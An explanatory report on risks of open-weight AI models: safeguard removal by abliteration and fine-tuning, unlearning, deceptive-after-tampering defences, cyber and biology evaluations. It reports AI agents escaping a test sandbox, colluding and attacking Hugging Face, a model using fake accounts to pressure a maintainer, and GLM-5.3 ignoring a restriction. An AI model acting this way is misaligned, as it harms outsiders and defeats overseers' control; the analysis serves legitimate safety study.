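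The paper's discussion more carefully describes the result as a limit on "standalone certification, not on the usefulness" of filtering. The argument refutes the idea that removing information is enough to guarantee slow relearning, but leaves intact the finding that filtered models know less when they are released. That still matters against abliteration, which supplies no new knowledge. Retraining the model also requires suitable material, and the attackers in this experiment already had questions with correct answers.

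### Removing a capability after training

A developer may discover a dangerous capability only when testing a finished model. Training a new model on filtered data would be expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to remove the capability from the existing one, which they call unlearning.

One common method, RMU, scrambles the model's internal activity when it processes text about the unwanted subject. In the experiments by Tamirisa and colleagues, RMU cut accuracy on the biology questions from 70.5% to 31.2%. Fine-tuning attacks raised it back to 64.9% on average, so most of the knowledge was either still present or very easy to relearn.

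Proud and Fram, who work at the AI company Reflection, published a broader test in November 2026. They looked for a method that would remove one capability, withstand both fine-tuning and abliteration, and leave related skills intact, but none of the methods they tested did all three. For safety, they tried to remove harmless knowledge, such as geography facts and the programming language Perl, as a stand-in for dangerous capabilities. The models they used had 67 million to 8 billion weights.

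A model may stop giving an answer but still recognise it. Proud and Fram trained two versions of Qwen3-8B to refuse geography questions, and both refused all 159 in the test. The researchers then had a much smaller model suggest answers, and asked the two versions whether each suggestion was correct. When the right answer was among the suggestions, the two versions picked it 90.8% of the time, compared with 96.2% for the original Qwen3-8B.

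This shows that the knowledge had survived, but an attacker would have gained little from it. Across all 159 questions, the procedure found the right answer 83.7% of the time, slightly less often than the smaller model's most frequent suggestion, which was right 85.2% of the time. Recognizing the right answer would help more on a subject where an attacker can find plausible answers but can't tell which is correct.

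Removing a skill was difficult to control. The original Qwen3-8B solved 93.9% of the Perl problems. When Proud and Fram applied RMU to all 36 of its layers, its score declined gradually at first, then fell from 45.5% to 11.4% in six training steps. They had set a limit on how much ability the model could lose in two other programming languages, Python and Bash. When they later tried to stop such runs at the right moment, the model often exceeded the limit for Bash before it had lost enough of its Perl ability.

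Changing a single layer did less damage, and all five runs removed about half of the model's Perl ability without exceeding the limits. However, eight training examples were then enough to restore at least half of the lost ability in each run.

Measurements of removal can be misleading because researchers often train a model using 32 bits for each weight and save it with 16, so very small changes can disappear in the rounding. In two early Perl experiments, one measure of removal was 2.3 to 7.2 times larger during training than in the saved files. A developer who tested only the version in training could believe that the removal had worked much better than it had. Rounding is not a defence against tampering, because it can erase the effect of a very gentle attack, but stronger attacks kept almost all their effect.

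Proud and Fram also tried to find the weights or features responsible for a fact before deleting it. None of the four methods clearly beat editing without such a search. With one method, accuracy on facts about film directors had fallen only 20 to 24 percentage points, from a starting level of 90%, when the edit began to damage related facts.

They conclude that removing a capability after training cannot by itself justify releasing a dangerous model. Their tests don't show how the methods would perform on real weapons knowledge or in much larger models. A small experiment by Rosati and colleagues, who removed a skill from a tiny language model, gives another reason for caution. An attacker needed 280 steps to restore the skill. After the researchers rescaled the weights without changing the model's answers, the attacker needed only 25, though they made this comparison just once.

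### Misleading whoever removes the refusals

*Fool's Gold* (Russinovich, 2026) proposes releasing a model that refuses harmful requests as usual but, if someone removes its refusals, answers fluently and gets important details wrong. This defence does not try to prevent abliteration. However, a person planning an attack could waste time and money on instructions that fail, and would have no easy way to tell which answers to trust.

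Russinovich creates this behaviour by simulating abliteration during training and rewarding the altered model for plausible answers that contain a critical error. Separate training keeps the unaltered model's refusals and ordinary answers close to the original model's.

A model can learn a behavior that appears almost only after tampering. Russinovich trained Qwen3-14B to write a harmless, fixed marker in response to certain prompts. When the training included simulated abliteration, the marker appeared in 0.55% of answers before real abliteration and 99.98% after. With ordinary training, it appeared in 78.31% before and 0.14% after.

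Russinovich then applied the full defence to eight models and attacked each one. In the seven that met the study's targets, 51% to 90% of answers to dangerous chemistry and biology requests contained an error that would make the procedure fail. This was 27 to 84 percentage points more than in attacked models without the defence. An AI model graded the answers, and when Russinovich adjusted the results using a human expert's checks, the estimated benefit fell by roughly half.

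A test that measures only compliance could miss this benefit. On StrongREJECT questions about illegal goods and services, attacked versions of Qwen3-14B scored 0.74 with the defence and 0.79 without it, but 91% of the defended model's answers had a fatal flaw, compared with 32% of the undefended model's.

An attacker can recover some correct information by comparing many answers, because the errors may vary while the correct details recur. With 64 answers per request, Russinovich reconstructed a fully usable procedure for 2 of 24 requests on Qwen3-14B and for 15 of 24 on Qwen3.5-27B. Fine-tuning the attacked Qwen3-14B on another model's answers also cut its rate of fatal flaws from 83.4% to 29.5%. The defence does not protect against jailbreaks, which leave the weights unchanged, and it fails if an unprotected version of the model is already public.

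Some of the harm would fall on honest users of modified copies, who might not know that the original developer had trained the model to mislead them. The false answers also extend beyond the subjects used in training to other harmful requests for procedures. Someone investigating a threat for legitimate reasons could receive the same confident, false answers as a criminal.

There are also signs that the defence harms ordinary use. Russinovich asked seven of the models for details of legitimate laboratory procedures. On average, the defence lowered the share of correct answers by only about 1 percentage point before an attack and 3 points after one. The effect was larger for gpt-oss-20b, which gave a specific wrong value about 5 points more often with the defence than without it, even before any tampering.

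A wrong procedure may also be more dangerous than a correct one. In reviews of the attacked models' output, 6.9% of the defended models' answers were judged capable of increasing the hazard, compared with 1.3% of the flawed answers from undefended models. Russinovich has not released any of the defended models and says a safe release would need better checks on the false answers and a warning to users. The same technique could help a malicious developer hide misleading behaviour in a model.

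### What the defences cost and how long they need to last

Developers who remove knowledge from a model as a defence must decide how much to remove. Filtering appears to last longer when it covers a whole field, but this also deprives legitimate users of the most useful knowledge. A model trained on little virology would be less useful to a medical student, and one with no knowledge of software flaws could not help fix them. The developer would make this decision for everyone who uses the model, including people who never intended to remove its safeguards.

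Even successful filtering does not stop users from supplying the missing information later. Casper and colleagues report that a *Deep Ignorance* model with little knowledge of biological threats could still answer questions about them when given a relevant textbook or scientific paper. Many models can now find such documents by searching the web. One unlearning technique reduced this problem in the original model, but tampering undid the effect.

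Giving a filtered model a document may not fully replace the knowledge it lacks. Human experts are better than novices at finding answers in their field, and Casper and colleagues suggest that the same may be true of models, though they knew of no direct test on large models. A filtered model might read a correct answer from a page but struggle to find the right page, notice an error or adapt a procedure that failed.

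These defences can be useful without being permanent. Proud and Fram point out that an attacker with enough computing power could train a dangerous model from scratch, so the realistic aim is to make recovering dangerous capabilities as hard as possible. Delay can help if defenders use the time, for example to fix software flaws that a new model can find.

Counting training steps is a poor way to measure that delay. Casper and colleagues note that thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Raising the requirement from hundreds of steps to thousands would barely slow an attacker who already has suitable training material. Finding or creating that material might take much longer, especially for a subject the model never learned, but researchers don't yet know how much of an obstacle this is.

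The delay also ends for ordinary users as soon as a skilled group publishes a working copy.

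## What internal tests say about a released model

A developer cannot recall published weights, so it has to estimate before release what an altered copy could do. It usually does this by testing the model with some of its safeguards switched off. Evaluators test closed models the same way, and the scores often appear in the same chart. But the public can use the open-weight model in roughly the form the evaluators tested, while few people can use the closed one without its safeguards.

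### Why testers switch safeguards off

Refusals count as failures in a capability score. Suppose a model could build a working attack on 40% of the flaws in a test but refuses three quarters of the tasks at random. It would score 10%, and a developer who took that score as the limit of the model's ability would underestimate it by a factor of four.

For this reason, CAISI tested the abilities of GLM-5.2's US rivals with the providers' filters disabled, and switched the filters back on only to test the safeguards. It left every model's trained refusals in place, so a model tested with "safeguards off" could still lose points by refusing.

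A developer can test a version of the model that it never trained to refuse, or remove the refusals from a finished one. It can also train the model to be as dangerous as possible, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. These methods may produce much higher scores than turning off only the filters.

A test from July 2026 shows how differently such scores apply to open and closed models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and CAISI examined Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, shortly before its weights were due for release. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares it with closed US models tested without the system-level safeguards that their public versions have. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks, so its scores are a fair guide to what someone with the weights could get from the model without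 altering it.

Even for an open-weight model, an internal test score only approximates what users can get the model to do. The score may be too low, because users can retrain the model or connect it to better tools, or too high for ordinary users, who lack the evaluators' hardware and experience.

### What changes between a test and real use

| Condition | In a capability test | Closed model in public use | Open-weight model in public use |
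|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | Filters are often off, and sometimes refusals too | Both are on, except for some vetted customers | Filters are optional, and users can remove refusals |
| Tools and permissions | Evaluators choose them, usually in an isolated network | The provider and the customer's software set limits | Whoever runs the model decides |
| Budget | A fixed number of messages, tokens or attempts | Whatever the customer can pay for and the provider allows | Whatever hardware or rented time the user can afford |
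| Expert help | Specialists set up the test and read the logs | Varies widely | Varies widely, but skilled people share tools and altered copies |
| Number of users | One team | Up to many millions | Unknown |
| Monitoring | Evaluators record every step | The provider can see requests | Nobody watches, unless a third party hosts the model |
| Reversibility | Evaluators can stop the test | The provider can withdraw the model or an account | Nobody can recall saved copies |

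The software around a model can matter more than the model itself. In October 2026, Japan's AI Safety Institute ran GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench, the test built on known flaws in Chrome's V8 engine. The model averaged 0.61 points out of 16, while its predecessor, GLM-5.2, averaged 2.80, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

The institute checked its records and found that GLM-5.3 had never called the grading tool on 32 of the 41 tasks, so any attack it had written for those tasks received no credit. The evaluators then changed three settings that controlled whether the model reasoned before acting and could see its earlier reasoning. GLM-5.3's average rose to 8.34, while GLM-5.2's rose only to 3.37. The evaluators could not say how much each change had contributed.

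The first run alone would have suggested that the new model was less dangerous than the old one. The institute warns that users of an open-weight model, including attackers, can freely change its tools, the information they give it and their approach to a task. A model that fails under one set of conditions may still succeed under others.

Budget and monitoring can have opposite effects. UK AISI and CAISI also had Kimi K3 attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. In ten attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished once. The most capable US models, without their filters, averaged 28.5 steps.

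An attacker with a larger budget could make more attempts, but a real company might notice the first failed one and block the rest. The simulated network had no active defenders or defensive tools, and the model was not penalized for setting off alerts. The network's builders had also deliberately included an attack path. The test supports the claim that Kimi K3 can attack small, poorly defended networks once someone has got it inside, but it can't be used to estimate how often real attacks would succeed.

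Expert help is harder to measure. Vonk describes how an Anthropic researcher had GLM-5.3 attack a local copy of a popular browser for a day. The model found several unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. The researcher spent less than an hour on it. That is alarming, but the researcher was a specialist who could choose a suitable target and recognise progress. A beginner might need far longer, or might never notice that the model had gone wrong.

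A large number of users can partly make up for a lack of skill, because one person's discovery spreads to the rest. GLM-5.2 mostly withstood public jailbreaks in CAISI's hacking test. Yet Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that Jason Baker, a security consultant, said hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easy the model was to jailbreak. Forum talk is weak evidence because people boast, but forum users can try many more wordings than an evaluator can.

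### CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.3

CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3's hacking abilities on September 17, 2026. As Vonk reports, CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far, but put it about four months behind the best US models on a combined measure. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 scored 61.1% and the best US model scored 100%. On ExploitGym, another test of building attacks, GLM-5.3 scored 9.4% and the best US model scored 44.4%.

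Four organisations have reported ExploitBench results for GLM-5.3, and their figures range from 12% to 61%.

| Tester | What counted | GLM-5.3 | Closed model used for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | Partial progress | 54.4% | 78.0% (Claude Mythos 5) |
| CAISI | Partial progress, best of three attempts | 61.1% | 100% (best US score) |
| Japan's AI Safety Institute | Partial progress, one attempt | 52.1% | 32.6% (Claude Opus 4.8) |
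| Anthropic | Complete attacks only, 410 attempts | 12.2% | 13.7% (Claude Mythos Preview) |

Most of the range comes from how attempts are scored. Suppose a model earns 4, 8 and 12 of the 16 points in three attempts at one task. Its average score is 50%, its best score is 75%, and its rate of complete attacks is zero. All three are correct, but someone planning an attack would care most about the rate of complete attacks, while a defender looking for early warning might prefer the best score.

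The size of the gap also depends on which model GLM-5.3 is compared with. In Anthropic's figures, GLM-5.3 was almost level with Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had announced in April 2026 and shared only with selected defenders. The difference, 50 complete attacks against 56, could easily be chance. CAISI's figures show a wide gap because CAISI compared GLM-5.3 with the strongest US score it had.

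The lag of four months also needs some explanation. In its July assessment of GLM-5.2, CAISI combined many tests with a method from human examinations called item response theory. Each model i gets an ability θᵢ and each task j a difficulty δⱼ, chosen to fit the results as closely as possible:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. CAISI sets the scale so that a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. A model 400 points above a task's difficulty therefore has odds of 10 to 1, or about a 91% chance, of solving it. Plotting the best US models' abilities against their release dates produces a trend line, and an open-weight model's lag is roughly how long ago that line passed the model's ability.

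Estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones vary with the tests used. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry compared GLM-5.3 with leading closed models on an index from the research group Epoch AI. The UK's AISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched a Claude model from February 2026 on narrow hacking tasks and one from November 2025 on another measure. A gap of four to seven months is a reasonable summary.

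These lags compare the models' abilities but not who can use them, which matters more for an ordinary user. Vonk reports that the US models ran without safeguards in CAISI's test. He does not specify which safeguards were off, but CAISI had switched off only the filters in July and may have done the same again. Either way, the best US score came from a configuration that most of the public could not get. An ordinary Claude Fable 5 customer, for example, would have run into its classifiers.

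GLM-5.3's score, by contrast, is for a model that anyone can download. For offensive work, an ordinary user could probably get more from it than from a stronger closed model, even though it is several months behind. Vonk similarly concludes that the comparison mainly shows who gets the version without safeguards.

Removing GLM-5.3's refusals would probably add little on simulated multi-stage attacks. According to *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026), the security company Irregular tested the officially released weights on 13 such attacks, and the model refused none of them. It completed three at least once, Irregular's best result for an open-weight model. It could not complete the other ten in those tests, even though it did not refuse them.

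Hardware is a bigger barrier to ordinary users than money. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion weights, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, while the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash has 320 billion. At 8 bits each, the full model's weights would need at least ten data-centre processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each. But the Japanese institute estimated the usage charges for all 41 ExploitBench tasks at $679, or about $17 per task, which a private person could afford through a hosted service.

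The tests may also overstate the model's abilities. ExploitBench runs V8 by itself, without the sandbox and other protections of a complete browser. The flaws it uses are public, so a model may have seen descriptions of them in training. When Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs, code that GLM-5.3 had reconstructed from memory contributed to about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined. A model that remembers the original program can spot what has changed, but it would not have this advantage with a company's private code.

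### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

CAISI tested GLM models with their trained refusals intact. OpenAI tested a case closer to the worst one before it released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, malicious fine-tuning, which goes well beyond removing refusals.

The researchers first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests, until it almost stopped refusing. They then trained separate versions for biology and hacking. They collected tasks related to creating biological threats and let the biology version browse the web during training. They gave the hacking version programming tools and trained it on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text.

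The altered gpt-oss performed worse in both biology and hacking than OpenAI's o3, a closed model that the company had judged to be below its "High" risk level in both subjects. In biology, a model reaches that level if it could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. In hacking, a model reaches it if it could remove an existing obstacle to large-scale attacks, for example by automating them from start to finish.

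The altered gpt-oss scored slightly higher in biology than other open-weight models, but on most of the tests, existing open models came close without any malicious training. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might slightly increase what open models could do in biology, without substantially advancing it. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

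The study set a useful standard because it assumed safeguards would fail. It also assumed an attacker with experience of training models, suitable data and plenty of computing power. An ordinary user has none of these, though one well-equipped group could do the training and share the modified model. The main weakness is that OpenAI judged its own product against its own threshold. An attacker who found better training material might also have got further.

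The finding about gpt-oss has held up better than the comparisons with other models. The published weights are the same as in 2025, and much stronger open models have since appeared, so gpt-oss now adds less to what an attacker could find elsewhere. But o3 is no longer a good stand-in for a leading model. An attacker in late 2026 can also use newer agent software or fine-tune gpt-oss on the answers of stronger models, neither of which the 2025 tests could cover.

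The conclusion does not carry over to current releases. OpenAI's argument relied on the altered model being both weak in absolute terms and close to its open rivals. GLM-5.3 builds complete attacks almost as often as a model that Anthropic chose not to release to the public, so a developer could no longer argue that such a model is weak at hacking. The comparison with rivals is a question of marginal risk, meaning how much a release adds to what existing models can already do.

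### What a two-week delay could achieve

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, 2026, and said the weights would follow in about two weeks. Baptista and Chen, reporting for Reuters, quote Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI as saying he knew of no Chinese lab that had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before.

Two weeks is long enough to learn something about a model's abilities. UK AISI and CAISI published preliminary results for Kimi K3 seven days after its launch and four days before its weights were due. Testing this early meant they ran only a selection of their hacking tests, because of the way Moonshot hosted the model. The Japanese institute's first score for GLM-5.3 shows how badly a quick test can mislead when nobody has time to read the records.

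CAISI's public assessment of GLM-5.3 came out about three weeks after the weights were due, too late to affect their release. Z.ai and its partners may have learned a lot in private before then. However, Z.ai gave an approximate release date when it announced the delay, which suggests that it did not expect to find a reason to cancel.

The delay also gave defenders a chance to fix software. Anthropic had used a similar approach with Mythos Preview, and Fasano and colleagues report that selected defenders, who had months to work, used that model to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Two weeks is short because each possible flaw must be confirmed and then fixed. Blanco cites an experiment in the paper that introduced the CyberGym test, in which 759 crashes yielded just nine confirmed, previously unknown flaws after manual checking. Newer models may produce fewer false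 leads, but someone still has to write each fix, test it and persuade users to install it.

Z.ai could use the time to improve its own service and the model's refusals. The released model refused more than 90% of clearly harmful requests in Anthropic's tests. Without a matching result from mid-August, there is no way to tell how much of that refusal rate came from the extra work.

The delay did little to reduce the risks that begin once people can download the model. Z.ai had said that only verified users would get the most sensitive hacking functions, through a "trusted access" programme. A company can enforce this on its own servers, but after publication it would work only if the released weights lacked those abilities. In tests published after the release, GLM-5.3 scored 52.1% and 61.1% on ExploitBench, compared with the 54.4% Z.ai reported at launch. The released weights evidently still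 had the abilities, and anyone who downloaded the model could still remove its refusals.

A staged release is therefore most useful when the developer is willing to withhold the weights if it finds something alarming. It can also reveal mistakes in the safety training and give defenders time to prepare. If the developer publishes the weights anyway, the staged release provides protection only for about as long as it delays publication.

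### When a test affects outsiders

So far, internal tests have served as evidence about what might happen after a release, but two tests in July 2026 themselves had effects outside the laboratory.

In the first case, OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills in the ExploitGym environment when the agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face's infrastructure. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the evaluation group METR, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been communicating with each other. About 700 of them joined the attack. Hugging Face, which had no part in the test, had to defend itself.

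In the second case, AISI was testing Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and its hacking safeguards turned off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that no harm had resulted, but the maintainer had been targeted in a test without agreeing to it.

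By mid-August, Anthropic and independent security researchers had also disclosed cases of agents leaving test environments and hacking outside systems, according to *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026). A model whose weights are private can still act outside the laboratory, and testing a model with its safeguards off can be risky if it can reach the internet.

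These cases are evidence of misconduct by the models. No member of the public asked for either attack, so the cases should not count as examples of misuse or as measures of what an ordinary user could achieve. Refusals, filters and account bans are meant to prevent misuse by stopping people who want to do harm. Misconduct can start with a legitimate task, so preventing it depends more on isolation, narrow permissions and monitoring of the agent.

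In a separate test, Irregular explicitly forbade the open-weight model GLM-5.3 to reproduce code from memory, but the model repeatedly did so and used the code to reach correct answers. Although this was harmless in itself, Pogorelec reports that Irregular advises testing how well a model follows restrictions before giving it more access.

A compliance rate cannot show whether abliteration makes this kind of behaviour more likely. OpenAI's agents got out even though the company had professional staff and a purpose-built environment. A private person who connects a capable agent to a home computer has fewer ways to contain it, and often nobody else is monitoring it.

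### Reading a result as evidence about ordinary users

Before applying a test result to ordinary users, a reader should check:

1. **The version.** Can the public get the same weights or service that the evaluators used?
2. **The safeguards.** Were the filters off, the trained refusals removed, or both? For a closed model, who else can use it that way?
3. **The set-up.** Which tools did the model have, and did the evaluators confirm that it was using them properly?
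4. **The effort.** How many attempts, how much money and how much specialist attention did each success take?
5. **The scoring.** Does the figure measure willingness, partial progress or a complete result, and is it an average or the best of several tries?
6. **The target.** Did it have working defences, and could the model have seen the answer in training?
7. **The instigator.** Did a person ask for the harmful act, or did the model go beyond its instructions?
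8. **The date.** Have better tools, modified copies or stronger open models appeared since the test?

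## How much harm easy removal adds

The marginal risk of releasing a model is the harm attackers can do with it beyond what they could already do with other software, other models and search engines, given their targets' defences. A test can show that an altered model builds working attacks without showing that anybody is worse off because of the release.

### A framework for marginal risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out a way to estimate marginal risk for one kind of misuse at a time. They adapted it from the methods that computer security teams use to analyse threats. It has six steps:

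1. Identify the threat: what the misuse is, how someone would carry it out, and what resources that person has.
2. Establish how much of this misuse already happens, or could happen, without open models.
3. List the existing defences, both technical and legal.
4. Look for evidence that open models add risk beyond what those defences can handle.
5. Ask how easily defenders could adapt, including by using the same models.
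6. State the uncertainties and assumptions behind the answer.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found the analysis incomplete in six. On their own, those six could not show that open models had increased the risk, though the gaps did not make them wrong.

Under this framework, the added risk depends on the kind of misuse. In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged that open models added little risk in the automated search for software flaws, because attackers had used automated tools for years and defenders could use the models too. They judged the added risk considerable for fake sexual images of real people. Once someone had published an image model tuned to a particular person, people with no editing skill could easily produce such images.

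The answer also depends on what a release is compared with. Kapoor and colleagues mention earlier technologies and closed models as possible baselines, but warn against assuming that a closed release is safe, because its safeguards can also fail. The right baseline for measuring what removing refusals adds is the same open-weight model with its refusals intact.

Suppose a country suffers 1,000 serious hacking attacks a year, and then a developer publishes a capable model. Attacks would rise to 1,080 if nobody could remove the model's refusals, but they rise to 1,100 because people can. The release has added 100 attacks, and removal accounts for only 20 of them. The other 80 come from the model's ability, its low price and the lack of monitoring. Most evidence about open models and crime concerns the total effect of release, which is the 100 attacks in this example.

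### Hacking: a capable model that seldom refuses

One possible threat is a person with modest skills who uses a self-hosted model to break into a small organisation's network. This person already has free tools that probe software for weaknesses, and may be able to jailbreak a closed model. The organisation may have several layers of defence, so that one flaw does not expose everything. Some software makers also pay outsiders to report flaws.

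In February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users had successfully used open models to automate the search for flaws. Their low estimate also assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them.

The gap between open and closed models is a rough measure of that advantage. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

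The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks that ranged from beginner to expert level, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex. The seven-month figure comes from simulated networks, where GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because the test used only a few networks. AISI also could not tell whether the model stalled because a step was too difficult or because it lost track of a long plan.

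AISI did not assume that open models would match the large jump in hacking ability that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April 2026. GLM-5.3, launched about four months later, came close to Mythos Preview in Anthropic's tests.

Open models can also add risk by doing the same work more cheaply. At the developers' advertised prices, an attempt on one of AISI's simulated networks cost about $85 with either Claude model and $46 with GLM-5.2. On the short tasks that both models solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, about 45 times as much as DeepSeek V4-Pro at $0.28. An attacker who expects most attempts to fail would gain a lot from the lower price, even if the cheaper model were no more capable.

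GLM-5.3 completed three of Irregular's 13 multi-stage scenarios. Pogorelec reports that the scenarios drew on real incidents and required the model to choose a route and recover from failed approaches. In the three it completed, GLM-5.3 started from one compromised application, reached internal services, worked across several machines and extracted the target data. It also wrote and repaired its own scripts.

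GLM-5.3 still trailed leading models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). In Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, GLM-5.2 did best on self-contained technical tasks. Irregular saw closed models make similar progress on multi-stage attacks starting with GPT-5.2 in December 2025, about eight months before GLM-5.3's launch.

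These results suggest that open models add more risk in hacking than they did in 2024, but they provide little evidence that removing safeguards is the cause, since GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's scenarios. AISI also saw few refusals in its tests, mostly from DeepSeek V4-Pro on tasks that involved working out how a finished program works, and the evaluators got past those by retrying a few times. For this kind of work, the 20 attacks in the invented example might be closer to zero, except perhaps in long automated attacks that a single refusal could interrupt.

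### What real attacks show

In November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in attacks that used AI agents. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reports that attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold model access. The agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

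This is stronger evidence than a laboratory test that AI is adding to real attacks, but it is weak evidence about the effect of removing refusals. People who buy resold access usually do not have the weights, so they cannot edit them. Those who run an open model might use an altered copy, a jailbreak, or the original with a neutrally worded request. Unaltered copies of GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 will often build attacks, so the use of an open model in a crime does not imply that anyone had altered it.

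Soon after GLM-5.2's release, Saxe's *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* predicted a change of this sort. Saxe argued that attackers had previously faced serious obstacles to using AI agents but could now run a capable one privately on eight data-centre processors. Saxe also expected that training the model to accept any request would be trivial. The British report fits the prediction of cheaper and easier attacks, but the unaltered model already offers both privacy and low cost.

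AI researcher Lambert said in early October that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3. The model had roughly reached the level of Mythos Preview, its weights had been public for over a month, and little seemed to have changed. Lambert therefore thought that even an accidental release of Mythos in April would have sped up existing trends without causing a sudden jump in risk.

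How much the lack of reported cases shows depends on how often investigators can identify the model used in an attack. A victim usually sees the intrusion and perhaps some code, which may not reveal which model the attacker used. A self-hosted model also leaves no records with a provider. Attackers may spend weeks inside a network before anyone notices, and any public report comes later still.

Suppose criminals used GLM-5.3 in ten serious attacks during its first six weeks, and investigators had a 5% chance of publicly tracing each one to the model in that time. The chance that they traced none of them would be 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. With 100 such attacks, it would be 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. Six weeks without a publicly traced attack is therefore good evidence against a very large increase in attacks, but it can't rule out a smaller one.

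Some predictions would have been easy to check even without knowing which model was responsible. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) quotes the podcast host Rob Wiblin as saying in April that it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals obtained Mythos. If GLM-5.3 had brought down hospitals or power grids across a country, people would have noticed. Lambert's argument is strongest against predictions of this kind.

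The evidence had become less reassuring by October 30, when Lambert published that post. People were calling the month "Black October" because of a surge in disclosures of critical software flaws, including one in GitLab, and reports of hacks had increased. Lambert largely stood by the earlier argument but was "nervous about it", and doubted that "fine" was the right word for the expensive changes the software industry would have to make.

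The disclosures are also hard to interpret, because a flaw can become public when a defender finds it and prepares a fix, or after somebody has already exploited it. More disclosures may therefore mean more danger, more repair work, or both. Lambert saw the strain on security responders as a sign that the system was working. That is plausible, but responders would also be strained in the early weeks of a serious crisis.

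Lambert also points out that finding a flaw is only one step towards doing harm. Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could take files from the computer of any Firefox user who opened it, but a criminal would still have to get people to visit. The need for further steps limits some attacks, but it is less of a limit on attacks like the three that Irregular describes, in which the model carried out many of the later steps.

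### Biology: the novice trial

In biology, one threat is a novice who wants to make a dangerous virus from its published genetic sequence. Much of the relevant information is already public. Kapoor and colleagues cite two studies in which language models did not significantly improve access to this information compared with the internet, and they suggest that information may not be the main obstacle. A novice also needs materials, equipment and practical skill.

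In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could help with the practical part. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in summer 2025. The tasks modelled the stages of making a virus, using a harmless one. Participants received goals but no instructions.

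The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The other 76 used the internet with AI tools blocked. The people who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

The main measure was the share of participants who completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant.

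With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish. At the rates they saw, they calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success.

Some of the other results favoured the AI group. It succeeded more often at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance, and it succeeded about six days sooner on average. It also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. In an analysis of all the tasks together, designed after seeing the data, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

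Mid-2025 models probably helped these novices modestly without making them competent virologists. Participants struggled most with DNA assembly, for which the models often suggested the wrong sequences and materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because videos are better than text at showing how to handle cells.

The trial is a poor guide to what a novice could do with a model in late 2026. Its participants mostly used models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. People can now download a stronger model overall, GLM-5.2. According to CAISI, it roughly matches GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released almost four months after the trial ended. Newer models may also make fewer of the errors that held people back in DNA assembly, and users have had more practice. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. But if the main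 obstacle is manual skill, improved written answers may still help less than test scores suggest.

The trial also simplified the threat. Hong and colleagues supplied a working laboratory and materials, which a person acting alone would have to obtain, and split the work into separate tasks. A novice who did well in the trial might still be unable to carry out the whole process elsewhere.

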